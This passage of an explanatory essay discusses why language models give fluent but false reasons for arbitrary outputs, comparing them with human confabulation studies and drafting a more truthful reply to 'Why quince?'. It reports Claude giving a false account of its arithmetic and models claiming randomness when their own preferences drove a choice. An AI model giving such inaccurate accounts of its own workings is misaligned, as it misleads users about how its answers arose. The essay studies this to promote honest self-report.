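People also construct reasons for arbitrary choices. Comșa and Shanahan cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who reviewed evidence of this in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason.

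Comșa and Shanahan also cite work by Petter Johansson and colleagues on choice blindness, which *Aligning to Illusions* looks for in models. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice and went on to explain why they had preferred that face. When discussing Claude's false account of its arithmetic with Scientific American, Lindsey similarly said that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either.

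The comparison with the stocking shoppers suggests that models learned to explain chance outputs from text in which people explain their choices the same way, and that a fluent reason is weak evidence in either case. It doesn't make the model's reason true. The position of the stockings influenced the shoppers through their own perception and judgement, even though they weren't aware of it, whereas nothing inside the network favoured "quince" over "apple". People asked about an arbitrary pick can also say "no reason, I just picked one", which is often the best answer.

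### A truthful answer to "Why quince?"

Sarkar's suggested disclaimer includes the words "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". That avoids a false story, but it also leaves out the partial reasons that a model can often identify correctly. A fuller answer could be:

> You asked for any fruit, and quince is a less common answer that still fits. I think something like apple was more likely, but I can't look up the exact odds. My words are usually picked with some randomness, so there may be no reason you got quince and not apple. If you asked again, you might well get a different fruit. I could tell you what's good about quinces, but I don't know that any of it influenced my answer.

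The first sentence gives a reason quince was possible, which anyone can check against the request. The word "usually" allows for a temperature of zero. If the context still contained reasoning such as "pick something rarer", the answer should mention it.

In casual conversation, a shorter version would do, such as "It fits what you asked for, but I could also have said something else." Saying "just as easily" would be too strong when apple was 20 times as likely.

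"It was random" would not be a good answer on its own, because it doesn't explain why quince was possible at all. Results from Betley and colleagues also show that a model may say this when its own preferences influenced the pick. If quince came out in 40 per cent of runs, the model would have a strong leaning towards it that the user might want to know about.

Developers could train a model to give the longer answer every time, but that answer would then become another stock phrase. The answer should depend on the case. If a user asks why the model named Paris as the capital of France, it should say that Paris is the capital, without adding that it might give a different answer next time.
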